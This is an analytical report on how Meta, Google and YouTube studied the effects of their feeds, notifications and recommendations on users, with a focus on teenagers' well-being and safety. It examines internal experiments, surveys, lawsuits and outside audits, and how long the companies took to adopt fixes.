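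Likes mattered less to people in the test, and teenagers on both platforms described good effects on themselves and others. One participant was pleased that nobody else would notice when a post flopped. But older Facebook users, who had not worried much about likes to begin with, were no less concerned about receiving them. People also found it harder to spot popular posts, which may help explain why engagement fell. One said that a hundred thousand likes might make a meme worth reading when they would otherwise have scrolled past it.

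Critics of Meta have claimed that Project Daisy reduced social comparison, and according to the Harvard paper's summary, it had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. But in 2020 staff showed Zuckerberg a slide stating that the test had not changed overall measures of well-being, the Wall Street Journal later reported. Both could be true, because like counts are a small part of anyone's life, and a teenager can worry less about them without becoming measurably happier. The slide is still a reason not to describe Project Daisy as a proven mental health treatment that Instagram withheld.

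The slide is also weaker evidence of no benefit than it may look. If hiding like counts improved well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for one user in five and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need survey answers from about 39,000 people in each group. If it could identify the affected fifth in advance and survey only them, it would need about 1,600 per group.

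Authors can stop worrying about how many likes other people see on their posts only if the counts are hidden from those people too. In a test that hid counts from one user in ten, chosen at random, nine-tenths of a participant's audience would still see them, so the test would understate the benefit of hiding counts from everyone. It would also miss any harm that appeared only when counts were hidden from everyone, such as good posts by unknown authors going unnoticed.

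Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended a launch, citing the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics, but called the case for it "a judgment call". They advised against launching on Facebook, where the issue was "not a top concern for people". Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so a result averaged over all ages was weak evidence about them.

The Instagram launch was due on March 3, 2020, but didn't happen. A later document listed two options: launch after more research and some adjustments, or block the change because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021, 14 months after the planned date, Instagram released hidden counts as an option that was off by default. The company said some people had benefited from them and others had found them annoying, so it was giving everyone a choice.

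People disagreed about like counts, so giving them a choice was sensible, but Instagram could have hidden the counts by default, at least for teenagers. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on themselves, according to Meta figures from 2021, so the May 2021 release ended the response lag for almost nobody. Meta was not required to hide teenagers' like counts by default until 2026, more than six years after it announced the test.

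### A week without Facebook

Project Mercury tested the whole product instead of one feature. In 2019 Facebook began planning research on how its apps affected well-being, polarization, news consumption and daily social life. Its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen and had people stop using Facebook for a week.

The results became public in November 2025, in a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. According to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then cancelled further work, blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A staff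 researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were bad and kept quiet.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects. According to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he argued that they could not and that the work ended for this reason. Stone said the pilot found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, as other public deactivation studies had found.

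Expectation effects are a problem for studies that ask people to stop using Facebook. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they have the pill or the placebo, but people know whether they have stopped using Facebook. Someone who has read for years that social media causes depression may report feeling better after a week away, whether or not the break itself helped. The staff researcher and Stone may agree about the data. If Nielsen chose at random who would stop, then stopping caused the difference between the groups, but part of that effect may have come from what people expected.

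Stone's conclusion still goes too far. He said that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform", but people who believe Facebook is bad for them may believe it because they have noticed how they feel after using it. If only they improve, the reason could be expectation, or they could have been right about how Facebook affects them. The pilot alone could not separate these explanations. Researchers could have made some progress by randomly giving participants different accounts of what earlier studies had found. If the reported benefits changed with the account, expectation would explain at least part of them.

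Unlike most academics, a company can change the ranking for some users without announcing it, wait several months, and then survey both groups about their mood without mentioning the change. Users don't know which version they have, so differing expectations can't bias the comparison. Such an experiment would also have been more useful to engineers than a deactivation study, which may show that Facebook makes people feel worse but doesn't identify which part of Facebook to fix.

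The plaintiffs' case on Project Mercury relies on documents that were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta asked the court to strike them. The quoted results concern people who left Facebook, so Congress would not have learned much from them about teenage girls on Instagram. The results did give Meta a good reason to run a better study, and Meta says the pilot failed, not that it answered the question.

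### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments they had run. They had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad. They had then trained a model to predict these ratings and lowered the scores of posts it predicted users would rate bad.

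*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that when Facebook tested demoting objectionable posts, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tested demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in the feed than the first test had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change.

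Demoting more posts can reduce total views by less if each post is demoted more weakly. As a hypothetical example, suppose every post would get the same number of views without demotion. A strong version demotes 4% of posts and removes 80% of their views, which cuts total views by 3.2%. A mild version demotes 10% of posts and removes 20% of their views, which cuts total views by 2%. The mild version also leaves the worst posts with 80% of their views.

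Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne said that the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no power over such decisions. Because he said "solely", his statement does not contradict the summary, in which a fall in visits was enough to make the team look for a weaker remedy, even if executives later weighed other things.

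Facebook paid bonuses to teams that significantly raised engagement, including how often people visited, according to a deposition by Joshua Simons, a former research scientist at the company who is now a British member of parliament. Lieff Cabraser (2025), a law firm representing the school districts, quotes the deposition. Simons also recalled a colleague who had worked on ways to stop showing new mothers ads that made them feel bad about their bodies, but who could not get the changes released because people would have clicked on fewer ads. This is one witness's account, selected by lawyers for one side, but it is consistent with the history of Project Daisy and the "bad for the world" test.

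The fall in visits is hard to interpret. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people visit less when a feed becomes worse for them, so the strong demotion might have removed posts they enjoyed. Those posts could still have been harmful, since users had been asked about the world rather than themselves. A person can enjoy a post that misleads or insults millions of others, and measures of that person's satisfaction don't include this harm. The demotion might also have removed arguments that people had been opening Facebook to check on but would have been happier without.

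### When a longer test reverses the result

When a change made for users' sake reduces visits, the fall may not last. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces an account by five of the company's analysts of a test on Facebook notifications. Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, choosing those that its software predicted they would rate most highly in a survey. At first these users visited less. The analysts suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year this group was using Facebook more than the comparison group.

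The published account doesn't give the size of the gain, and a company has good reason to publicize a result showing that being considerate benefits the business. But the company would have had no reason to invent the initial loss. A team with a two-week deadline would have seen that loss and very likely abandoned the idea.

Instagram reduced notifications by another method. Its earlier software sent them to people who were likely to click. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimates how much a notification raises the chance that someone opens the app. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of opening it anyway and 92% with a notification, while another's chance rises from 20% to 35%. The earlier software would favour the first person, despite the smaller gain, while the new method favours the second. Instagram sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. The change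 spared people who would have visited anyway, but those who still received notifications might include people trying to use Instagram less.

Google found a similar conflict between short and long tests in search advertising. Showing more ads usually increases clicks at first. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes this short-term effect from the effect once users have changed their behaviour. People who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness.

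To measure the learning, Hohnhold and colleagues showed one group more ads than another for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. Because this method gave an answer only at the end, they also showed the extra ads to a different set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same ads that day as the long-term group but lacked its months of experience, so comparing the two showed the learning as it happened. The learning roughly followed an exponential curve, fast at first and then levelling off.

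A made-up example shows why this matters for a launch decision. Let a site show 10% more ads, and let users gradually become 15% less likely to click on each one. With a learning time of 60 days, revenue after t days, relative to the old version, is

R(t) = 1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

| Length of test | Change in revenue on the last day |
| --- | --- |
| First day | +10% |
| 2 weeks | +6.6% |
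| 8 weeks | 0% |
| 3 months | −2.8% |
| 1 year | −6.5% |

Google acted on its results by changing its ad ranking in 2011 to account for long-term effects, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

In both the notification and the advertising experiments, annoying users eventually lowered a metric the company already tracked. A long test that measures only visits and revenue will detect that kind of harm. It will miss harms that users tolerate or that keep them coming back, unless someone also asks users how they are doing.

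### Measurements that would have shortened the lag

The most useful addition to Project Daisy would have been a large enough survey of the teenagers who worried most about likes. An average over all users could hardly have shown whether hidden counts helped them. If the survey had found a benefit, Instagram would have had a much stronger case for hiding teenagers' counts by default in 2020. If not, it could have worked on something more effective instead of spending 14 months on a setting that few people would use.

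To detect compulsive use, companies could have asked people how much time they wanted to spend, compared that with the time they spent, and tracked the gap in every holdout experiment. This would have required little more than a survey question. People may misjudge how long they meant to stay, but if the error was similar in both groups, it would mostly cancel out when comparing them.

To detect harms that spread between users, a company has to change the product for whole towns, schools or countries and compare them with others. These experiments are much less precise, because 40 towns count as closer to 40 participants than to several million. The company also risks losing revenue across an entire area. The 2018 survey that found no effect of the "meaningful social interactions" ranking on well-being compared individual users, so it could not have detected a harm of this kind.

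Better measurement would not have removed all of the delay. Facebook already knew that the stronger "bad for the world" demotion reduced objectionable posts, but it chose the weaker one because the stronger one also reduced visits. It did not know whether that loss was permanent. To find out, it could have given most users the weaker version and kept a small group on the stronger one for a year, as it did with notifications. A holdout that began in November 2020 would have given an answer by the end of 2021.

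## User surveys at Instagram and the delay in protecting teenagers

Users can describe some harms, so a company can often find them without an experiment. From 2018, Meta (Facebook until October 2021) surveyed hundreds of thousands of people about compulsive use, body image and sexual messages from strangers. Haugen's leak made some of the results public, and lawsuits have revealed many more. The school districts suing Meta quote internal documents and depositions at length in their brief, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

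### Compulsive use

In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users about "problematic use" and compared their answers with their activity over the previous month. According to an email to Zuckerberg, 55% of users had mild problematic use and 3.1% had severe problematic use. The company published only the 3.1% figure, as an upper bound on the share of US users with problematic use. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, added the two figures together in its press release *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025) and reported that 58% of users had some level of addiction. This overstates the finding, because someone with a mild problem may only feel guilty occasionally about the time they spend.

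In 2019 the researchers reworded their questions to follow the format of mental health scales and surveyed 42,000 people in several countries. They defined use as problematic if people "very often" or "all the time" felt guilt or a lack of control over it and also had damage to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. By this definition, 12.5% had problematic use. The questions and the countries had both changed, so the problem hadn't necessarily quadrupled in a year. But even 3% of Facebook's users was millions of people, as Zuckerberg acknowledged in his deposition.

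Meta's main remedy at the time was a screen showing people how long they had spent on its apps, but in 2020 staff discovered that it was miscounting. In 2021 Instagram added "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, but left it off by default. Staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it, and uptake was 0.45%. Meta announced that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but 90% of 0.45% is only about four people in a thousand. In 2023 Meta added a setting to silence notifications, which staff had been proposing in various forms since 2017, and 0.26% of Instagram users turned it on.

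### Body image

Instagram surveyed 2,503 users aged 13 to 17 in 2019, and one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling began on Instagram, as did 10% of those who had felt down, sad or depressed. A 2019 presentation based on another survey, of 22,410 users, contained the line that became famous after Haugen's leak: "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

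That line leaves out the denominator. A 2020 presentation has a more careful version, in which 32% of teenage girls said that *when they felt bad about their bodies*, Instagram made them feel worse. If 60% of girls had felt bad about their bodies, 32% of them would be about 19% of all girls, which is still a great many people but fewer than one in three.

In September 2021, Meta defended Instagram by saying that many teenagers had reported benefits. The researchers had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, more of the girls who had it said that Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. The research therefore did not show that Instagram was bad for girls in general, but that was a poor reason to leave the body-image problem alone. Instagram could have recommended fewer posts about dieting without taking anything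 away from a lonely girl who used it to talk to friends.

All of these answers depend on teenagers correctly judging what caused their feelings, which is hard. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to poor mental health among adolescents. But the surveys identified a group of users and a type of content that Instagram could investigate.

In October 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended keeping the ban. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, on condition that Instagram did not promote the filters in its gallery. An internal document listed growth and competitiveness among the key considerations. Staff also worked on software to detect posts likely to make people compare their appearance unfavourably with others', so that Instagram could recommend fewer of them to vulnerable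 teenagers. For a tenth of teenagers, these posts made up 57% of the recommendations on Instagram's Explore page. A former employee testified that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not approve the project.

Meta's researchers studied the question again during the 2023–24 school year, and Reuters reported their findings in October 2025. They surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined the posts Instagram had shown them. Of the posts shown to the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% were close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for the others. The posts may have made these teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have lingered on such posts and so been shown more. In either case, the recommender was showing more of this content to the teenagers least likely to benefit from it.

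### The Bad Experiences survey

Between June 27 and July 8, 2021, Instagram ran its broadest survey of this kind, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, with 237,923 respondents. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant to Instagram, explains in Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* that the survey aimed to capture the different kinds of bad experience people had, how old they were and what they thought to do about it. The researchers' slides, filed as a court exhibit in January 2024, show that the survey covered 22 issues and that the software picked five at random for each respondent (Instagram, 2024). People could answer that they had experienced an issue in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all.

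The best-known result is that 51.6% of respondents had at least one bad experience in the past week. The 22 issues included seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a picture and feeling that too few people saw one's posts, so even technical problems counted as bad experiences. However, 51.6% is the share who reported at least one of only five issues. If all 22 were equally common and unrelated, about 96% of people would have experienced at least one. The same people often have several problems, so the true figure would be lower than 96%, though still above 51.6%.

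The answers to individual questions are more useful. For ages 13 to 15, they include:

| Experience in the past week | Share of respondents aged 13 to 15 |
| --- | --- |
| At least one of the five issues asked about | 54.1% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they did not want to see | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
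| Were the target of bullying | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | More than 8% |

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Meta had lowered the initial figures after a reassessment. Meta pointed out that the survey did not define an unwanted sexual advance, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted, and some probably included clumsy compliments. But a precise definition would also be a problem, because a 13-year-old may not know whether a stranger's message meets it.

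The order of the questions may have made the figures for teenagers too low. Respondents who reported a bad experience had to answer a series of follow-up questions before giving their age, while the others went straight to the age question. Only 67.5% of respondents reached it, and those who reported a bad experience had more chances to give up. People with complaints may also have been more willing to start the survey, which would have raised the figures.

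In response to follow-up questions, 93.8% of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances said the advances came from someone they did not know, and 68.6% said they came through direct messages or chat. Instagram therefore had good reason to restrict messages from strangers.

Instagram also asked many of the questions of a holdout group that had not received the changes its community teams made in the first half of 2021. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. The changes had reduced reports of disturbing violence and of trouble posting, but concern about data privacy had increased. The researchers found no significant difference on the other issues they compared. Instagram could use the survey to measure whether a fix had made any difference to users, which it could not do with the company's public safety statistics.

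### Why the published figures were so much lower

Those statistics relied on prevalence, the share of views that go to content the platform counts as breaking its rules. Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05 to 0.06% of content views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. In the survey, the share of people who said they had seen bullying in the past week ranged from 10.6% among those aged 45 and over to 31.1% among those aged 22 to 26.

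Much of this gap comes from counting views in one case and people in the other. If each view has a probability p of being a violation, the chance that someone sees at least one in n views is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.05%, the result depends heavily on how much a person looks at:

| Posts and comments seen per week | Chance of seeing at least one violation |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 22.1% |
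| 1,000 | 39.4% |

So a prevalence of 0.05% is compatible with a third of users seeing bullying every week. The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly among users. If they are concentrated among a few, fewer people see violations, but each of them sees many more.

Unlike the prevalence metric, the survey also counts posts that humiliate someone without breaking a rule. The metric misses almost all sexual advances in private messages too, because it is based on views of posts. Instagram already had another survey, TRIPS, on experiences that broke its rules, and the researchers wanted the new one to cover causes of bad experiences that TRIPS left out. Counting complaints would not have helped much, because only 1% of people with a bad experience finished submitting a report, according to testimony in the school districts' case.

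Meta's spokesman Andy Stone has said that prevalence metrics and surveys of users' perceptions measure two different things and that the company acts on both. DigiBanglaTech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026) reports that when the figure on nudity became public in 2026, he again noted that it came from a survey of users, not a review of posts. The two measures do differ, but Meta regularly published the prevalence metrics, which produced tiny percentages, and kept the survey results private. A parent deciding whether to let a child use Instagram would want to know how likely the child is to receive a sexual message in a given week, which could not be determined from the published figures.

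### What happened to the findings

Béjar returned to the company in 2019, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. On October 5, 2021, he sent survey results to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. He argued that the company should set goals for reducing bad experiences as users described them, because enforcing its rules would deal with only a small part of the problem. Mosseri met with him, but Zuckerberg did not reply. Two years later, in November 2023, Béjar described the survey to a Senate subcommittee and asked for laws requiring companies to collect and publish such data.

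Meta replied that surveys like this one had led it to create features such as warnings on potentially hurtful comments, and that it had released more than 30 tools to support teenagers and parents. According to Claims Journal (2026), Mosseri said in a March 2025 deposition that Meta does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic".

The strength of that objection depends on the survey question. People often misjudge why they feel depressed, so the objection is serious for a question about whether Instagram caused their depression. It matters much less when someone reports receiving a sexual message from a stranger in the past week. Instagram could also have checked a sample of those reports against its records, with the respondents' permission.

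Meta repeatedly got the same warnings from its surveys. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of NYU Stern introduce their online catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies from 2018 to 2024, which they collected from court filings and whistleblowers' documents. They argue that together the studies show social media to be unsafe for adolescents. Haidt and Rausch campaign for a minimum age of 16 for social media. Because their catalogue relies on leaks and lawsuits, it can't show what share of Meta's research pointed to harm. It is more useful for finding when the company first had evidence of a particular problem and how often that evidence recurred.

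### Private accounts by default

On a private Instagram account, only approved followers can see the posts. In 2019 strangers could still tag, mention and message the owner, which many users did not expect. Meta executives already knew about unwanted contact. In August 2018 Guy Rosen, then a senior executive, had written to Mosseri about strangers finding girls on the apps and messaging them, which he said was where "all the bad stuff happens".

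In autumn 2019 an Instagram researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making every teenager's account private by default and limiting tags, mentions and group messages to people the teenager was connected to. The growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year with the private default. In April 2020, according to *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*, leadership told the researchers that Instagram would not create new default interaction settings for private accounts.

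After making the decision, leadership asked two researchers for a story to explain it. They wrote a note in support, arguing that the limits would stop new users from forming good connections with people they did not know. That would be a real loss, since many teenagers use Instagram to find others who share their interests. But because the researchers were explaining a decision already made, their note is weak evidence of leadership's reasons.

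Meta estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, or about 1,300 over the first year for every monthly user lost. The brief multiplies the daily figure by 365 and describes the result as 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors that Meta's delay allowed. This goes further than the evidence, because the estimate was a forecast and the brief does not establish that adults sent all of the messages.

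Child safety was a low priority for at least some teams at the time. Fortune (2024) quotes a chat from July 2020 in which an employee asked what the company was doing about grooming. A colleague answered "somewhere between zero and negligible" and said that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half". In August, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching private defaults immediately. The growth team objected that this would reduce the number of teenagers using Instagram each day by 2.2% within five years, and the launch did not go ahead.

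The company changed its mind in 2021. In March Instagram announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. On July 27 it announced that new users under 16 would default to private accounts. The default did not apply to existing teenage users or to anyone who had given a false age. The survey that produced the 13% figure on unwanted advances closed on July 8, before this default was announced, although the brief cites the figure as a sign that the default was inadequate. The figure is better evidence about the March restriction on messages, which clearly had not solved the problem.

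An internal review in February 2022 found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults, because the restriction did not cover accounts whose age Instagram could not predict and let through senders who had given no age. Missing ages may also help explain why Instagram did not make existing accounts private. It did not ask new users for a birthdate until December 2019, and in April 2020 it had an age for only about 55% of users. That could justify acting slowly on older accounts, but not a delay in protecting teenagers whose ages Instagram knew.

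Instagram announced Teen Accounts in September 2024, with private settings for existing as well as new teenage users. The brief dates the change for existing accounts to the end of that year. The lag in months therefore depends on which teenagers and which warning are counted:

| Clock starts at | New users under 16 (July 2021) | Existing teenage users (December 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosen's email (August 2018) | 35 | 76 |
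| Researcher's proposal (about October 2019) | 21 | 62 |
| First refusal (April 2020) | 15 | 56 |
| Second refusal (August 2020) | 11 | 52 |

The Tech Oversight Project gives a lag of seven years, counting from 2017 and ignoring the partial fix of 2021. Meta could reply that it protected new users within a year of deciding not to launch in August 2020. The researcher's proposal is probably the most informative starting point, because by then the company had a specific remedy as well as a description of the problem. Five teams were ready to launch by August 2020, so the company spent most of the 21 months between the proposal and the partial fix deciding whether to accept the loss of users. Teenagers who already had accounts waited more than three years longer for protection.

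### Teen Accounts and tests of them

Teen Accounts are private by default, limit messages to people the teenager follows or is already connected to, restrict sensitive content and silence notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Unlike the optional tools, these protections apply to everyone Instagram identifies as a teenager. Many teenagers avoid them by giving a false age. An early internal estimate was that 30 to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults, and other estimates were as high as 60%. Instagram now uses software to look for teenagers who claim to be adults.

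In September 2025, Béjar and academic researchers from New York University and Northeastern University published a test of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. Using test accounts, they found that eight worked well, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented how its tools worked. It also said teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact, and spent less time on Instagram at night.

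Both accounts could be accurate. Testers who look for ways around a filter can defeat it even if it protects most teenagers most of the time, and counting failed tools gives a minor one the same weight as the limits on messages. But Meta has not published data that would let outsiders check its claims. A survey like the one from 2021 would be a better test. Meta could have introduced Teen Accounts in some countries a few months before others, asked teenagers in both groups about unwanted advances in the past week, and published the difference.

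Meta has also defended the defaults as a way to limit overuse. In a statement carried by Egypt Independent, the company said that the defaults encourage teenagers to leave the app at night and that parents can limit daily use to as little as 15 minutes. The limit depends on parents setting it, so it has the same weakness as the earlier optional tools.

The dispute reached a jury in New Mexico in March 2026. Safety advocate Zamaan Qureshi testified that studies had found Instagram's teen safeguards not very effective (Dinzeo, *Instagram teen safeguards fall short, advocate says in New Mexico Meta trial*, 2026). The court later ordered stronger protections for Teen Accounts in the state and twice-yearly public compliance reports (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026).

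## Outside tests of YouTube and TikTok recommendations

Anyone can open YouTube or TikTok and record what it recommends, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have done this since at least 2014. Researchers call such a test an algorithm audit, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes as repeatedly and systematically feeding a system inputs and inferring from the outputs how it works. An audit can show that a recommender offers harmful videos to a certain kind of account, but it is much harder to show how many real people get those videos and watch them.

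### How outsiders test a recommender

The cheapest method is to collect recommendation chains. A program opens a video without logging in, records what YouTube recommends next, and often opens those videos in turn. It can repeat this from the same starting points every day, so the method works well for tracking changes over months. But YouTube has no viewing history for the program, so it gets default recommendations, which may differ a lot from a regular viewer's.

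To study personalized recommendations, researchers use test accounts, also known as sock puppets. They choose an account's age and country, and program it to watch some videos and skip others. If two accounts differ only in what they have watched, any difference in their recommendations comes from the recommender or from chance. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used automated browsers on machines inside the country, with the language set to Kyrgyz. It recorded homepage and sidebar recommendations, search results, and autoplayed videos, and used each test account only once so that one run could not affect the next.

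Real users can also donate their viewing histories, which show what a platform recommended to them and how they responded. But a history can't separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022). Someone who watches increasingly extreme videos may have been recommended those videos or may have searched for them.

The main weakness of automated accounts is that they do not choose as people do. Suppose YouTube offers 20 videos each time, two of them extreme, and the mix never changes. This is the chance that different viewers will watch at least one extreme video in ten choices:

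| Viewer | Chance per choice | Chance in ten choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test account that picks at random | 10% | 65% |
| Person 50 times less likely to pick an extreme video than any other | 0.2% | 2% |
| Person five times more likely to pick one | 36% | 99% |

The recommendations are identical in every row. The test account fairly represents what YouTube recommends, but 65% is a bad estimate of what either person would watch.

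### YouTube before January 2019

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by views to ranking them by watch time. This was an improvement in one respect, because a misleading title can win a view from someone who leaves after ten seconds. According to Bloomberg's 2019 investigation, Susan Wojcicki, who took over YouTube in 2014, embraced a target of one billion hours of watch time a day, which the site reached in October 2016. By a widely repeated estimate, about 70% of viewing comes from recommendations, which would be about 700 million hours a day at a billion hours a day in total.

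Outside researchers had found a problem with YouTube's recommendations by 2014, when O'Callaghan and colleagues published *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, a study of extreme-right videos. Around 2016 a privacy engineer at Google suggested to YouTube's policy chief that the site keep videos that were "close to the line" of its removal rules but stop recommending them. YouTube turned the proposal down. After the US election in November 2016, an employee said in a meeting with Wojcicki that extreme publishers had dominated the most popular election videos. This started a wide discussion but led to no immediate change in policy.

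Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's algorithm, began measuring its recommendations from outside the company and published some of his results in a 2017 essay, *How YouTube's A.I. Boosts Alternative Facts*. In 2018 the Guardian reported on the subject, and a US senator warned that bad actors might be able to manipulate the recommendations. Public tests were particularly useful because YouTube's lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos.

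In March 2017 large advertisers withdrew from YouTube after their ads ran beside extremist videos, though that dispute was about ad placement, not recommendations. That autumn Wojcicki proposed a radical overhaul of the site to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who rejected it. Even if adopted, it might have rewarded creators who thrived on outrage. In early 2018 an employee created an internal category for "alt-right" videos and found that it was among the most popular on the site, along with music, sports and gaming.

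In February 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a video spread that called the victims "crisis actors". Wojcicki responded in March by announcing a small text box, with links to sites such as Wikipedia, under videos that disputed well-established facts (The Star, *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, 2019). The box gave viewers some context, but YouTube could still recommend the videos.

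On January 24, 2019, BuzzFeed published a test in which its reporters followed YouTube's recommendations. Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that YouTube announced the following day that it would begin to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, starting with a very small set in the United States. Subscribers could still get recommendations for these videos, and anyone could find them by searching.

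The change relied on human evaluators to rate videos and on software that learned from their ratings. YouTube could not have designed it in one day, so BuzzFeed could at most have affected the timing of the announcement. The response lag in the United States was four to five years counting from the 2014 study, or two to three counting from the engineer's proposal. YouTube eventually adopted something very close to that proposal, so it probably spent most of that time deciding whether to act rather than working out what to do.

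### What the 2019 change achieved

By June 2019, views of this content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States, according to Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* gave a figure of 70% that December. The second figure measured watch time instead of views, covered only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to, and compared four weeks in September and October with January. It is therefore not an update of the first, though people often treat it as one.

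Neither figure shows how much less of this content people watched overall. If Americans watched 100 hours of it in January, with 30 coming from non-subscribed recommendations and the rest from subscriptions, searches and links, a 70% cut in those 30 hours would remove 21. If the recommendations had supplied 80 of the 100 hours, the same cut would remove 56. YouTube did not give the split in its December post, but it reported that such content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. A share that small can still be many hours, since half a percent of a billion hours a day is five million.

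Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked YouTube's claims from outside the company in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended watching next, for a total of more than eight million recommendations. They trained software to recognize conspiracy videos from the title, description, transcript and comments. In a check against human judgment, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

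They found that the share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to about 3% by early June 2019. The steady decline began in April, about three months after the announcement, so April is probably a better date for when the change reached many users. Measuring from a peak tends to overstate the effect of any fix, though, because some of the increase in late 2018 might have faded by itself.

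The result was less encouraging when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations on popular videos. By this measure, the share started from a lower peak of 6%, reached its low point in May 2019, and then rose until it was only 40% below its level at the January announcement. In a hypothetical case, nine videos have 10,000 views each, one has 910,000, and conspiracy videos make up 10% of the recommendations on each. If YouTube cuts this to 2% on the nine small videos but changes nothing on the large one, the unweighted share falls to 2.8%. The share weighted by views falls only to 9.3%, so most viewers would notice little difference.

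The change also affected some channels much more than others. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell to less than 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. Faddoul and colleagues suggested that creators might have learned to get around the new system, or that YouTube might have automated a manual process or relaxed its criteria, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

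The researchers found few recommendations about the three topics YouTube had named in January, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, although the site had plenty of such videos. They concluded that what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology". But their program never logged in, whereas *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) used test accounts with viewing histories. After these accounts watched videos promoting September 11 conspiracy theories, one of the three topics, the share of such videos among their recommendations rose from 14% to 43%. In the same test with anti-vaccination videos, the share rose from 2% to 13%. When the accounts switched to videos debunking the September 11 theories, their recommendations improved again.

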